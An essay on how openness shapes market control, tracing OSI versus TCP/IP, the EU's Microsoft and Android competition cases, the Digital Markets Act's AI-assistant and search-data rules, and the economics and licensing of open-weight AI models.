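In the 1970s, companies could hardly connect computers from different makers. IBM had a network system for its own machines, and Europe's telephone monopolies were planning their own systems. In 1977, British delegates asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to write standards that would let any maker's computers work together, as the historian Andrew Russell recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013). The project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), was partly a strategy to open the market to competitors of IBM and the telephone monopolies.

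Its rival was TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that today's internet runs on. The Internet Protocol gives each machine an address and carries data in small packets, and the Transmission Control Protocol puts the packets back in order and resends any that are lost. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the basic design in 1974. Cerf first sought an international standard, but in 1975 a committee dominated by telephone engineers rejected his group's proposal. He then joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Kahn developed the protocols with a small community of contractors.

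OSI was far more representative. Delegates from ten countries came to its first full meeting in 1978, and any interested party had a right to take part. Each standard had to pass through four stages of approval. Computer engineers wanted packets to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted a connection set up in advance, as in a phone call. The committees settled the dispute by including both, which made OSI larger and more complicated. IBM, whose dominance OSI threatened, also sent skilled delegates. John Day, a member of the US delegation, recalled that IBM skilfully manipulated the other delegates when they quarrelled.

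TCP/IP had beaten OSI by the mid-1990s. OSI still looked certain to win in 1988, when the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy only OSI-compatible computers after August 1990. But many OSI standards were late, and companies had to buy the documents from ISO on paper. TCP/IP already worked and cost nothing. ARPA had funded versions for popular operating systems, including Berkeley's Unix, and had forced its own contractors to switch to it on 1 January 1983.

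Russell argues that OSI failed because it was so open that everyone with a right to take part could also obstruct. Some internet engineers who were there put more weight on timing. Replying to Russell's article on a mailing list, Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, called the history pretty accurate but thought it dwelt too much on the standards process. TCP/IP already had more users, and a larger network is worth more to each person who joins. Fidelman (2013), in *OSI*, agreed that ordinary users cared little about whose process was better and wanted to reach the people already online.

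The two explanations support each other, since OSI's slow committees gave TCP/IP time to gather users. The difference in governance that seems to have mattered most is that an OSI delegate could hold up a standard nobody could use yet, while an opponent of TCP/IP couldn't stop others from installing software that already ran. But TCP/IP didn't win through open participation alone, because it began with a small, military-funded group that had the power to order its first users to adopt it.

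The internet's engineers later acquired an unusual form of shared governance. In 1992 their senior body, the Internet Activities Board, favoured an OSI protocol as the successor to the Internet Protocol. Russell describes hundreds of engineers revolting against OSI and sacking their leaders. Crocker (2013, in *OSI*), who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls this a gross mischaracterisation. He argues that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance, and that the engineers were angry because the board chose it before the community had finished comparing the candidates. The IETF afterwards changed its rules so that the board no longer had the final say over standards and a committee drawn by lot from volunteers selected the leaders. This gave the IETF's members a way to replace decision-makers, whereas OSI's members had many ways to delay decisions.

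### The protocols Microsoft withheld

Microsoft's control of the PC became a European competition case because of the servers that office PCs depend on. A work group server stores shared files, runs printers and controls who can use them. Novell led in file and printer sharing in the mid-1990s, according to *Bargaining in the Shadow of the European Microsoft Decision* (Page and Childers, 2008). By 2004 Microsoft had 60% to 75% of the server market by most measures, according to the European Commission's official summary, *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007; the decision was made on 24 March).

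The dispute was about Active Directory, a Microsoft system that keeps an organisation's list of users, machines and permissions. Servers called domain controllers hold copies of the list and update one another. In 1998 Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for the information it needed to make its own servers work fully with the system, and Microsoft refused. A faster or more secure Sun server could still lose a sale because it couldn't work fully in a Windows network. Microsoft argued that it had no economic reason to shut rivals out. *Leveraging Monopoly Power by Degrading Interoperability* (Genakos et al., 2017) tested this argument with a model of demand for PCs and servers, and its estimates suggest that Microsoft did have an incentive, which was strongest around 2000.

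The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to disclose complete and accurate specifications of the protocols for file, print, and user and group services. The order covered communication between PCs and servers and between servers, but not Windows source code. Microsoft also had to update the specifications with each new version, according to the European Commission's *Commission concludes on Microsoft investigation, imposes conduct remedies and a fine* (2004).

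The hardest technical question was whether a specification would be enough. Microsoft told the court that domain controllers have to make the same assumptions about one another, because if one fails, the others must each work out the same new map of the network. It argued that a rival would therefore need its internal algorithms, and that disclosure would amount to cloning. Andrew Tridgell, the founder of Samba, a free alternative, replied that the protocols between domain controllers were the same in nature as the others and that Microsoft was only protecting a "bubble of secrecy". The Court of First Instance (2007) rejected the cloning argument and upheld the order.

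### What Samba obtained, and when

Samba lets a computer running Linux or another Unix-like system act as a Windows server. Its developers worked much as Phoenix had, by reproducing behaviour without copying code. They recorded the messages that Windows machines exchanged, wrote tests that sent similar messages to a Windows server, and changed Samba until it gave the same replies. But IBM's BIOS was a few thousand bytes long and hardly changed, while Microsoft kept adding to its protocols. By 2007 IBM, Apple, Sun and Novell all used Samba in their server products, yet it couldn't fully replace an Active Directory domain controller.

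The table shows how long the legal route took. Most of the dates are from Tridgell (2007), in *Freeing up the Windows workgroup protocols*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1998 | Sun asks Microsoft for the information |
| December 1998 | Sun complains to the Commission |
| March 2004 | The Commission orders disclosure within 120 days |
| September 2007 | The court upholds the order |
| December 2007 | Samba's developers gain access to the documents |
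| December 2012 | Samba 4.0 is released with an Active Directory domain controller |

Samba's developers got the documents nine years after Sun's request and 1,366 days after the decision, more than eleven times as long as the deadline allowed. Microsoft had meanwhile settled with Sun, Novell and other companies for about $3.6 billion in total. The settlements took Sun, the original complainant, out of the appeal. They also removed Jeremy Allison, a leading Samba developer employed by Novell, who had given evidence for the Commission's side.

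The final terms were better than Samba's developers had expected. A non-profit foundation made a single payment of €10,000 to Microsoft on behalf of all free software projects. *The PFIF Agreement* (Tridgell, 2007) explains that developers had to keep the documents confidential but could publish any code they wrote using them. Microsoft would not license its patents without a fee per copy, which free software projects can't pay because nobody counts the copies. But it listed the patents it considered relevant, so developers knew which ones to design around, and promised not to enforce any others against software that used the protocols. Within months Microsoft had published the protocols on its website for anyone to read.

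### Whether compelled disclosure worked

Disclosure gave Samba's developers a reliable reference, though it is hard to say how much of their later progress depended on it. They had a prototype domain controller before they saw the documents. In *A Quarter Century of SambaXP* (Lendecke, 2026), one of Samba's longest-serving developers credits a student in Cologne with working out for a bachelor's thesis how domain controllers update one another. He also says that Microsoft documented its protocols very well and cooperatively for many years after the case. At the least, the order spared volunteers a great deal of reverse engineering and made the legal risk of using Samba much clearer.

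The delay hurt commercial rivals more. Baseline reports that their markets shrivelled while Microsoft withheld the information. According to CDRinfo's *Microsoft Signs Open-source Deal, Under EU Pressure*, Samba survived to benefit because it wasn't a business and nobody could force it out of the market. The remedy, which was meant to restore competition, therefore gave the most help to a project that could survive without revenue.

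Fines didn't bring quick compliance either. The Commission fined Microsoft €899 million in 2008 for charging unreasonable prices for the documents until October 2007, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes €899 million penalty on Microsoft for non-compliance* (2008). A court reduced this to €860 million in 2012 because the Commission had let Microsoft restrict open-source distribution until the 2007 judgment, as Agence Europe's *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced* (2012) reports. With the original fine and an earlier penalty of €280.5 million, the total was about €1.64 billion, which may well have been a tolerable price for several more years of dominance.

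The design of an order matters as much as its speed. A settlement in the United States also made Microsoft license protocols, but Page and Childers found that it produced little apparent benefit. It left out communication between servers, which Samba needed, and allowed patent fees that open-source developers couldn't accept. The European order was useful because it covered that communication and the Commission eventually insisted on terms that free software could use. Someone competent also had to check the documents, since Microsoft announced several times that it had complied when it had not. Independent access to Microsoft's premises and code would have made checking easier, but the court ruled that the Commission had no authority to give an outside trustee that access.

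A regulator that wanted to open an AI interface this way would have to act much faster, because the time between Sun's request and the resulting documents was more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

### How control moves to the scarce layer

When one layer of a product becomes open and cheap, profit tends to move to a neighbouring layer that is still scarce, as it did with the PC. The business scholar Clayton Christensen called this pattern the law of conservation of attractive profits.

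Suppose a firm is willing to pay $3,000 for a working PC that costs $1,500 to make (both figures are invented). If IBM is the only maker, it can keep most of the $1,500 difference. If twenty makers can build the same machine, they undercut one another until the price is close to $1,500. But all twenty need an operating system that runs the customer's programs. If only one company sells it, that company can raise its fee by $100, and every maker will have to pass the increase on. The customer will still buy the machine because the price is far below $3,000. Cheaper PCs also sell in larger numbers, and the operating system's owner collects a fee on each.

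This fits Microsoft well. It fits Intel less well, because AMD sold processors that ran the same programs, which limited what Intel could charge. A layer is scarce when others can't replace it in time, whatever the reason, and the BIOS shows that legal protection alone doesn't guarantee this. IBM's BIOS was protected by copyright, just as MS-DOS was, but it was small and stable enough for others to replace. Windows was harder to replace because it was enormous and kept changing, and developers wrote their programs for it because it had the most users.

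The internet fits the pattern much less closely. TCP/IP made it cheap to connect computers, and the profits went to makers of routers, to telephone companies that owned the lines into people's homes, and years later to search engines and social networks. Nobody in 1983 could have predicted Google's rise by looking for the layer nearest to TCP/IP. Email is a different kind of exception. Control moved to the companies that run spam filters, such as Google and Microsoft, but they make little direct profit from it because they don't charge outside senders for delivery.

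Samba's recent history shows control moving away from the layer that the Commission opened, though perhaps not because it was opened. Lendecke says the good documentation lasted "until the cloud happened", and that user identity management is moving there. A company that checks its employees' passwords through an online service has less use for its own domain controller, free or otherwise. But companies had many other reasons to adopt cloud services, and would probably have done so even if Microsoft had never published any documentation.

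The reasoning can also become circular. If a layer counts as scarce only after someone has grown powerful there, no case could ever contradict the pattern. The pattern is more useful for asking in advance which part of a system everyone would still need if a given layer became free, and how long a substitute would take to build.

### O'Reilly's question about AI

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher and longtime advocate of open source, applies this history to AI in two essays. One begins in 1995, when Netscape and Microsoft each hoped to control the web by owning both the browser and the server. A free server, Apache, soon became the most popular. Anyone could add modules to Apache's small core without permission, while its rivals tried to build in every feature themselves. O'Reilly exaggerates when he says that Microsoft's server was then finished, since it kept a substantial share for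 many years. But neither company gained control of the web server, and other free software later overtook Apache without disrupting the web.

He concludes that a market stays open when people can easily swap one component for another, however any single part is licensed, so publishing a model's weights is only a first step. He worries that AI developers are moving more of a product's behaviour into the weights, where outsiders can't see or edit it, and he welcomes open agent protocols because they keep the parts separate. As models become cheaper and more alike, he expects competition to shift to context.

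In the other essay, *AI Sovereignty and the Architecture of Participation*, O'Reilly asks whether every open system is inevitably captured. The web broke Microsoft's dominance over PC software and then produced gatekeepers of its own. He thinks this cycle is natural in technology, and that rebuilding a captured system with better rules seldom works. His examples are Mastodon and Bluesky, which tried to recreate Twitter and haven't grown as large as hoped. He would rather build where a centralised model can't easily reach, such as protocols between services, or AI that is accountable to local democratic institutions.

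He also warns that if only the models are open, the owners of data centres, chips and electricity will gradually regain whatever control the models' developers gave up. "Open weights running on three companies’ servers is not sovereignty," he writes. The two essays therefore expect control to move in opposite directions, up to context and down to infrastructure. Both could happen, because a user might depend on one company for memory and on another for computing.

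The history supports a more hopeful answer to O'Reilly's question than the cycle suggests. Nobody has recaptured TCP/IP in more than forty years, and customers can still choose among many makers of PCs. Those layers stayed open while companies gained power elsewhere. O'Reilly's remedy is to open every layer, "all the way down the stack", but the methods that worked in these cases would not open the bottom layer of AI. Engineers using a clean room reproduced the BIOS for perhaps a million dollars, and a court order eventually led to protocol documents that anyone could copy for free. Anyone with a complete specification of a data centre would still need the tens of billions of dollars that O'Reilly says it takes to build the capacity to run open models at scale.

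## Android: open source code under one company's control

IBM lost control of the PC because other companies could reproduce the machine and Microsoft owned the operating system. Google still controls most of the phones that run Android, even though it publishes the code under licences that let anyone copy it, change it and sell phones with the result. Google owns the main app store and much of the software that apps depend on. For years, a phone maker that wanted to include the store and that software had to promise not to sell devices with anybody else's version of Android.

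### What Google publishes and what it keeps

Android's open source code contains what a phone needs to start up, show a screen, make calls and run programs. Most popular apps also need Google Play Services, a closed program that Google updates over the internet without waiting for the phone's maker.

Android's open code lets a taxi app read the phone's satellite receiver and connect to the internet. But to draw a map, find a passenger indoors or notify them that the car has arrived, the app usually relies on Play Services. The notification goes first to Google's servers, which send it to the phone over a single connection that all its apps share. This uses less battery than keeping a separate connection open for each app. Without Play Services, the taxi app may crash, or it may open normally but never notify the passenger that the car has arrived.

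Volunteers have written a free substitute for Google Play Services called microG, much as Phoenix rewrote IBM's BIOS. It handles many of the same requests, though it still uses Google's servers for notifications. It can't replace Google's certification. A banking app can check with Google whether the phone is certified and refuse to run if it isn't. Google signs the answer cryptographically, so microG can't produce a valid one.

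Google has also moved more of Android into closed code over time. Early versions of the open code included usable apps for search, music and calendars. Google later developed closed replacements and neglected the open ones. The licence on the published code stayed the same, but a phone built from that code alone could do less of what customers expected.

### The name, the tests and the contracts

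Google owns the Android trademark. A maker may put the name on a device only if the device meets a published list of requirements and passes a suite of automated tests, which check that it responds correctly to apps. Anyone can download and run the tests. A maker whose device passes still needs a separate licence for Google's apps.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) summarises the conditions attached to that licence. Under the distribution agreements, a maker that wanted the Play Store also had to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser. Under the anti-fragmentation agreements, a maker could pre-install the Play Store and Google Search only if it agreed not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google hadn't approved. Google also shared advertising revenue with makers and mobile networks that agreed not to pre-install a rival search service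 on a set range of devices.

The anti-fragmentation promise covered everything a maker sold, so even a small experiment was risky. As an invented example, suppose a company earns $200 million a year from phones that carry Google's apps and expects to earn $5 million from a tablet with a forked version of Android. If it sold the tablet, it could lose the licence for all its phones, and with it the $200 million a year it earns from them.

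Phone makers took the risk seriously. In September 2012, Acer canceled the launch of a phone running Aliyun, an operating system from the Chinese company Alibaba, just before the event. Alibaba said that Google had threatened to end its cooperation with Acer. Google considered Aliyun an incompatible version of Android, but Alibaba denied that it was a version of Android.

### What Amazon lost by forking

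Amazon sold no Google-licensed phones, so it had no such business to lose by forking Android. It released its first Fire tablet in 2011 with its own fork, later named Fire OS, and had to replace or do without the software that Google kept closed.

| Part of an ordinary Android phone | Terms for a fork | What Amazon did |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system code | Free to copy and change | Built Fire OS from it |
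| Play Store | Needs Google's licence | Opened its own app store |
| Maps and notifications for apps | Need Play Services | Built its own services and asked developers to adapt their apps |
| Gmail, YouTube and Google Maps apps | Need Google's licence | Went without |
| The Android name | Only for devices that pass the tests | Used its own brand |

The tablets sold well, helped by low prices and by Amazon's own books and videos, but the Fire Phone, released in July 2014, sold poorly. Within months Amazon took a charge of about $170 million, mainly for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers, and it stopped selling the phone the next year. The missing Google apps were part of the problem, since people can do without Google Maps more easily on a tablet than on a phone. The phone was also expensive, and only one network in the United States offered it.

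Developers had little reason to adapt their apps to Amazon's services, because the work takes time and brings few extra customers compared with the number on the Play Store. With fewer apps, a fork attracts fewer customers, which gives developers even less reason to do this work. Amazon could have broken this cycle if other manufacturers had also sold Fire OS devices, but the European Commission found evidence that Google's agreements had stopped several large manufacturers from doing so.

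In 2025 Amazon closed its app store on other companies' Android phones and began selling TV streaming sticks that run its own new operating system instead of Android.

### The European case, 2018 to 2026

The Commission decided in July 2018 that all three sets of terms were abuses of Google's dominant position, and that together they formed a single strategy to protect its search business. It fined Google €4.34 billion. In September 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the part of the decision about exclusive revenue sharing across a range of devices. It upheld the rest and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

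Google's last appeal failed on 2 July 2026, so the fine stands. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that people tend to stay with the apps that come with a phone, and that Google hadn't shown this was due to quality or preference alone. It also held that the anti-fragmentation agreements were liable to restrict the market for incompatible versions of Android. The Commission didn't have to prove what would have happened without the agreements.

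Google had already changed its European terms in October 2018. Makers could sell forked devices in Europe alongside licensed ones, and could license the Play Store without Search and Chrome for a fee, reportedly up to $40 a device. No large manufacturer has since built a successful European phone business on a fork. One reason may be that the remedy came a decade after the first Android phone, when developers and customers had long since settled on Google's services. Lifting the contractual ban also left apps dependent on Play Services.

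### Google's defence

Google argued that without common rules, Android would have split into incompatible versions and developers would have had to rewrite their apps for each one. It also argued that search advertising paid for Android, so phone makers got the system free and could sell cheap phones. In 2018 it counted more than 24,000 Android models from more than 1,300 brands.

China provides some evidence for the first argument. Google's services aren't available there, and each large phone maker built its own app store and notification system. Developers had to support several of these, and the industry formed an alliance to agree on a common notification standard. Fragmentation therefore created extra work, though Chinese companies still produced a huge range of apps and cheap phones.

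The evidence does not justify the ban on selling forks. Google could already use its trademark and compatibility tests to stop makers from selling incompatible phones as Android. A maker could have sold a clearly labelled fork alongside its certified phones without confusing anyone. Google's anti-fragmentation terms prevented this, and the EU courts rejected Google's justifications for those terms.

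The argument about price is stronger. A $40 fee would be a large part of the cost of a $100 phone, and someone has to pay for developing the operating system. But Google also offered to pay European makers to pre-install Search and Chrome, which could offset the fee. Advertising can subsidise phones this way without a contract that forbids forks.

### Private development and registered developers

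Google used to develop some parts of Android in public, where outsiders could watch and suggest changes. Since the end of March 2025 it has done all the work in private branches, internal copies of the code that only Google and its licensed partners can see. Google said that keeping the public and private copies synchronized had caused extra work. It still publishes the source code after finishing a release, and in 2026 it moved to publishing twice a year. Because of the change, developers who maintain a fork learn about new code later than the licensed manufacturers they compete with.

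In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity before people could install their apps on certified Android devices, even from outside the Play Store. Google planned to introduce the rule in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extend it to other countries from 2027. Developers must give their legal name and contact details and register each app. Google says the rule is meant to reduce fraud, because anonymous scammers can return under another name after it blocks their apps. It said it had found over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than from the Play Store.

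The people who run F-Droid, a catalogue of free software for Android, warned that the rule could end their project because many of its contributors would not or could not register with Google. After such protests, Google promised a way for experienced users to install unverified apps after extra warnings. Android forks are exempt from the rule because Google doesn't certify them. Before this plan, an ordinary Android user could install an app from any source without its developer having to deal with Google, which was one of the clearest differences between Android and the iPhone.

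### The Digital Markets Act

The Android case took eight years from decision to final judgment, and the EU's Microsoft case had also moved too slowly for many of the rivals it was meant to help. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law of 2022, sets duties in advance so that the Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse each time. The duties apply to "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms other businesses need in order to reach consumers. In September 2023 the Commission designated Google a gatekeeper for Android, Google Search and six other services, and Google has had to comply since March 2024.

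Article 6(7) requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the Android features that its own services use. Article 6(11) requires it to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair terms. According to SpaceDaily, breaking the Act can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google a total of €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting how app developers could tell customers about other offers (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

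The articles are short, and Google and the Commission disagreed about how they apply to AI. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened two specification proceedings. Such proceedings set out how a gatekeeper must comply, but involve no accusation of a breach and no fine. The Commission published draft measures in April and binding decisions on 16 July, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

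### Opening Android to other AI assistants

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can do things on an Android phone that an assistant the user installs can't. Suppose someone cooking dinner asks the phone to order everything on a shopping list. The assistant has to detect its wake word while the screen is off, find the list, open the supermarket's app in a hidden window, tap the right buttons and finish the order in the background. A rival that lacks access at any of these steps can't complete the order, however good its model is.

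The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services lists 11 features that Google must open, free of charge, on Android devices from all manufacturers. They cover ways to start an assistant, information about what the user is doing, actions in other apps, and the phone's computing resources, including the small AI models stored on it. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time. Most of the measures are due with Android 18, no later than 1 August 2027. Support for several assistants listening for different wake words is due a year later.

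The Commission's final decision in July gave Google more time and more control than the April draft. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the draft set deadlines in early 2027 and required Google to publish more progress reports. The final decision also lets Google restrict five features to assistants that pass a certification process. They include screen automation, which operates other apps on the user's behalf, and central access to the data that apps store on the phone. These are among the features a rival most needs to match Gemini.

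Google will draft the criteria, approve the bodies that certify assistants and appoint the body that hears appeals. It may also suspend an assistant when it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. A Wolters Kluwer article objects that some criteria are hard to check from outside, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". It also cites an earlier decision on Apple, in which the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits from interoperability.

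The European Commission limits Google's use of this power by requiring objective criteria, the involvement of independent certifiers and an answer within four weeks. Google also may not add commercial conditions. A small developer would have more protection than a mail operator has against Gmail's filter, but would still need a competitor's permission.

Google objects that the decision is too permissive. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, it argues that AI assistants already have safe access to Android's capabilities because phone makers help vet them, and that the decision gives outside apps powerful permissions without this safeguard. Apple (2026) raised similar concerns about the draft, including the risk that voice activation would record people by accident, though Apple has its own interest because the same DMA article applies to the iPhone.

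The security concern is reasonable. An attacker who tricked an assistant that can read messages and press buttons could empty a user's bank account, and consent is weak protection when few people understand what they are agreeing to. But vetting by phone makers does not address the Commission's complaint, which is about assistants that users choose and install themselves. A certifier that neither Google nor its rivals control could do the same checks with less conflict of interest.

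### Sharing search data with AI chatbots

When people search, Google learns which results they click and which they ignore, and it uses this to improve its ranking. It has had more than 90% of the European search market for decades, so no rival can collect as much of this data. AI chatbots that search the web need it too, and the July decision makes them eligible to receive it. Google's previous offer had excluded them. The data on offer had also lacked between 90% and 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data, and no rival had made meaningful use of it.

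A small search engine already gets plenty of common queries, such as searches for the weather, so shared data would help it mainly with rare ones. But rare queries are the hardest to share safely, because they are more likely to identify the person who made them.

The decision sets out several steps meant to solve this. Google first removes account names, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily link one person's searches together. It then deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names and street addresses. Finally, each person must belong to a group of at least 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language. If only 400 people in a town search in Basque on a tablet, for example, Google must either describe their location more broadly until the group is large enough or leave their queries out. The Commission says 95% of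 users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

Recipients must pass an independent audit before they get any data and every year afterwards. They may use the data to improve search but not to train general-purpose AI models or build advertising profiles. The data is at least a week old when it arrives, and each recipient can get it for no more than five years, which gives recipients a reason to develop their own technology. The price is based on Google's extra cost of supplying it. A recipient normally needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of search business there or, if it is newer, more than €50 million in investment. Established chatbot companies could meet these conditions, but a volunteer project probably couldn't.

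Google appealed against both decisions on 29 September 2026. Oliver Bethell, its senior director for competition, said that people bring their most personal questions to Search and that sharing them without adequate safeguards would do "irreversible harm to user privacy" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). Google also asked the General Court to suspend the search-data order while the appeal is pending, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Without a suspension, Google must start sharing the data in January 2027.

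Anonymised data can sometimes be traced back to people in ways that the designers of the anonymisation method did not foresee, and once rivals have copies, a court can't undo the disclosure. The Commission has kept the option to tighten the method if independent tests find weaknesses. That is sensible, but it would protect only data that Google had not yet shared.

### What a fork costs

The DMA gives rivals access to parts of Android that the open-source licence never covered, without requiring them to fork the system. The need for such a law is evidence that the right to fork had done little to limit Google's power.

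In 2019, US trade restrictions stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones, so Huawei had to rely on a fork of Android's open source code, which remained available. Its sales outside China collapsed, even though it was one of the world's largest phone makers, with thousands of engineers and its own closed app platform in development. Later US restrictions on chips make it hard to say how much of the fall was due to the missing apps. Losing Google's services made little difference in China, where Huawei's phones had never depended on them.

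The right to fork was valuable to Huawei, which would otherwise have immediately been left without an operating system. It also let Amazon sell millions of tablets without Google's permission. In both cases the fork protected the company that made it far more than it protected users of ordinary Android phones, who could not switch to it without giving up apps they relied on. Google could also make leaving harder without changing the licence, by adding useful new functions to Play Services instead of to the open code.

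## Open-weight models: what publishing a model does and does not disperse

A company that forks Android has to replace the closed Google services that most apps depend on, whereas an open-weight AI model is a set of files that anyone with suitable chips can run without any connection to its developer. But the chips are expensive, and the files alone are not enough to build the next version.

Many businesses adopted open-weight models during 2026. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one interface and measures usage in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in late November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending.

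### What a release may contain

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can publish them alone or with some of the material used to produce them.

| Part of a release | What it lets a recipient do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model without its developer, train it further and copy it |
| Code for running the model | Get the answers from the weights that the developer intended |
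| Training data | Look for errors, private details and copyrighted text, or train another model |
| Training code and recipe | Repeat the training, or change one step and measure the effect |
| Licence | Do these things legally, within whatever limits it sets |

The recipe includes the proportions of different kinds of data, the training settings, and the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

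Say a hospital downloads a weights-only model and finds that it recommends the wrong dose of a drug. The hospital can train the model on its own computers to give the right dose, without showing patient records to anyone. But it can't find out whether the error came from one bad web page or a hundred, or what else the model learned from those pages. With a fully open model such as OLMo, the hospital's engineers could search the training text for the drug's name, remove the bad pages and, if they had the money, train the model again. For this reason, *Unbundling AI Openness* objects to sorting models into open and closed, and argues that each component of a model has its own effects on innovation, security, accountability and control.

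Licences vary too. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, and barred everyone from using the model's answers to improve rival language models. Many newer licences are looser. Over 80% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences that allow modification and commercial use, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), which reports data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

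### The dispute over "open source AI"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* in October 2024. OSI's software definition requires developers to supply the source code, the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. According to the FAQ that accompanies the AI definition, the preferred form for an AI system consists of the parameters, the code that prepared the data, the code that trained the system, and all the training data that the developer can legally share.

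The rules for data depend on its legal status. Developers must share data that anyone may redistribute. For data that is public but not freely redistributable, or that others can buy, they must say where to get it. If they can't share the data, as with medical records, they must describe it in enough detail for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

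When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo, Pythia and three others passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable newer open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

Critics disagree about whether the definition requires enough. Advocates of open data wanted it to require publishing the whole training set. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that privacy, copyright and other laws make large datasets very hard to distribute across borders, so such a rule would disadvantage open projects against secretive ones. Open Future, a European think tank, calls the compromise pragmatic in *The Open Source AI Definition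 is a step forward* (2024), but would have reserved the term "open source" for systems with open data. It prefers a scale like the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which has three tiers. Peter Zaitsev, the founder of the software company Percona, similarly criticizes the OSI's approach as "one size fits all" in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*. The OSI wanted a single threshold so that anyone could tell whether a system complied.

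The dispute matters more for scrutiny than for concentration. With full data, outsiders could find out why a model behaves as it does, but few of them could build a rival, because they would still need the computing power.

### What it costs to run a trillion parameters

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Developers often store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, so one trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes (GB). An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least seven chips. An operator would use eight or more, because the model also needs memory for the conversations it is processing. According to The Next Web, the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a one-trillion-parameter model, in October 2026.

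The largest open models need far more memory. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). At 4 bits each, they take up 1,390 GB, which requires at least eighteen chips, or in practice three servers with eight chips each. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, which cuts calculation by a factor of about 27 but doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October, starts from the same base model, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists it in a 4-bit format.

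Most users pay someone else to run such a model. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that this is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The price gap is wider in other comparisons. *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, and that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 on a test of web-page design.

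If the hospital sent Kimi 1,000 requests a day, each with 20,000 tokens of notes and a 1,000-token answer, it would pay 5 cents per request, or $50 a day. If it instead rented 24 chips at $2.50 an hour each (an invented rate), it would pay $1,440 a day. Renting would become cheaper only at almost 29,000 requests a day. A hosting company can fill the same machines with requests from hundreds of customers, so the right to run a very large model oneself is mostly useful to hosting companies and very large organisations.

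Many more people can run smaller models. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads for which the model's size is known, and those above 100 billion for only 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, since a host can download a model once and serve it to a million people.

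### What openness leaves concentrated

The best-known academic critique of open AI is *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024), published in *Nature*. It accepts that openness can bring transparency, which lets outsiders examine a system; reusability, which lets them use it for their own purposes; and extensibility, which lets them build on it. The most open systems offer all three and allow some kinds of oversight. However, Widder and colleagues examine what AI systems are made of, including models, data, labour, development frameworks and computing power, and find that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI.

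Recipients of a published model can build on it, but somebody else designed it. Open datasets only partly solve this problem, according to *Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023). Collections such as the Pile and Common Crawl let outsiders study what went into a model. But *Open (For Business)* observes, in a passage quoted in Open Future's *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), that preparing data for a leading system is far more complicated than downloading a dataset. People have to select, clean and label the data, and a large company can pay for much more of this labour than a volunteer project can.

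Large companies can also get labour from open projects, including frameworks such as Meta's PyTorch. Widder and colleagues argue that some companies invest in open AI in ways that let them set development standards and benefit from outside contributors' unpaid work.

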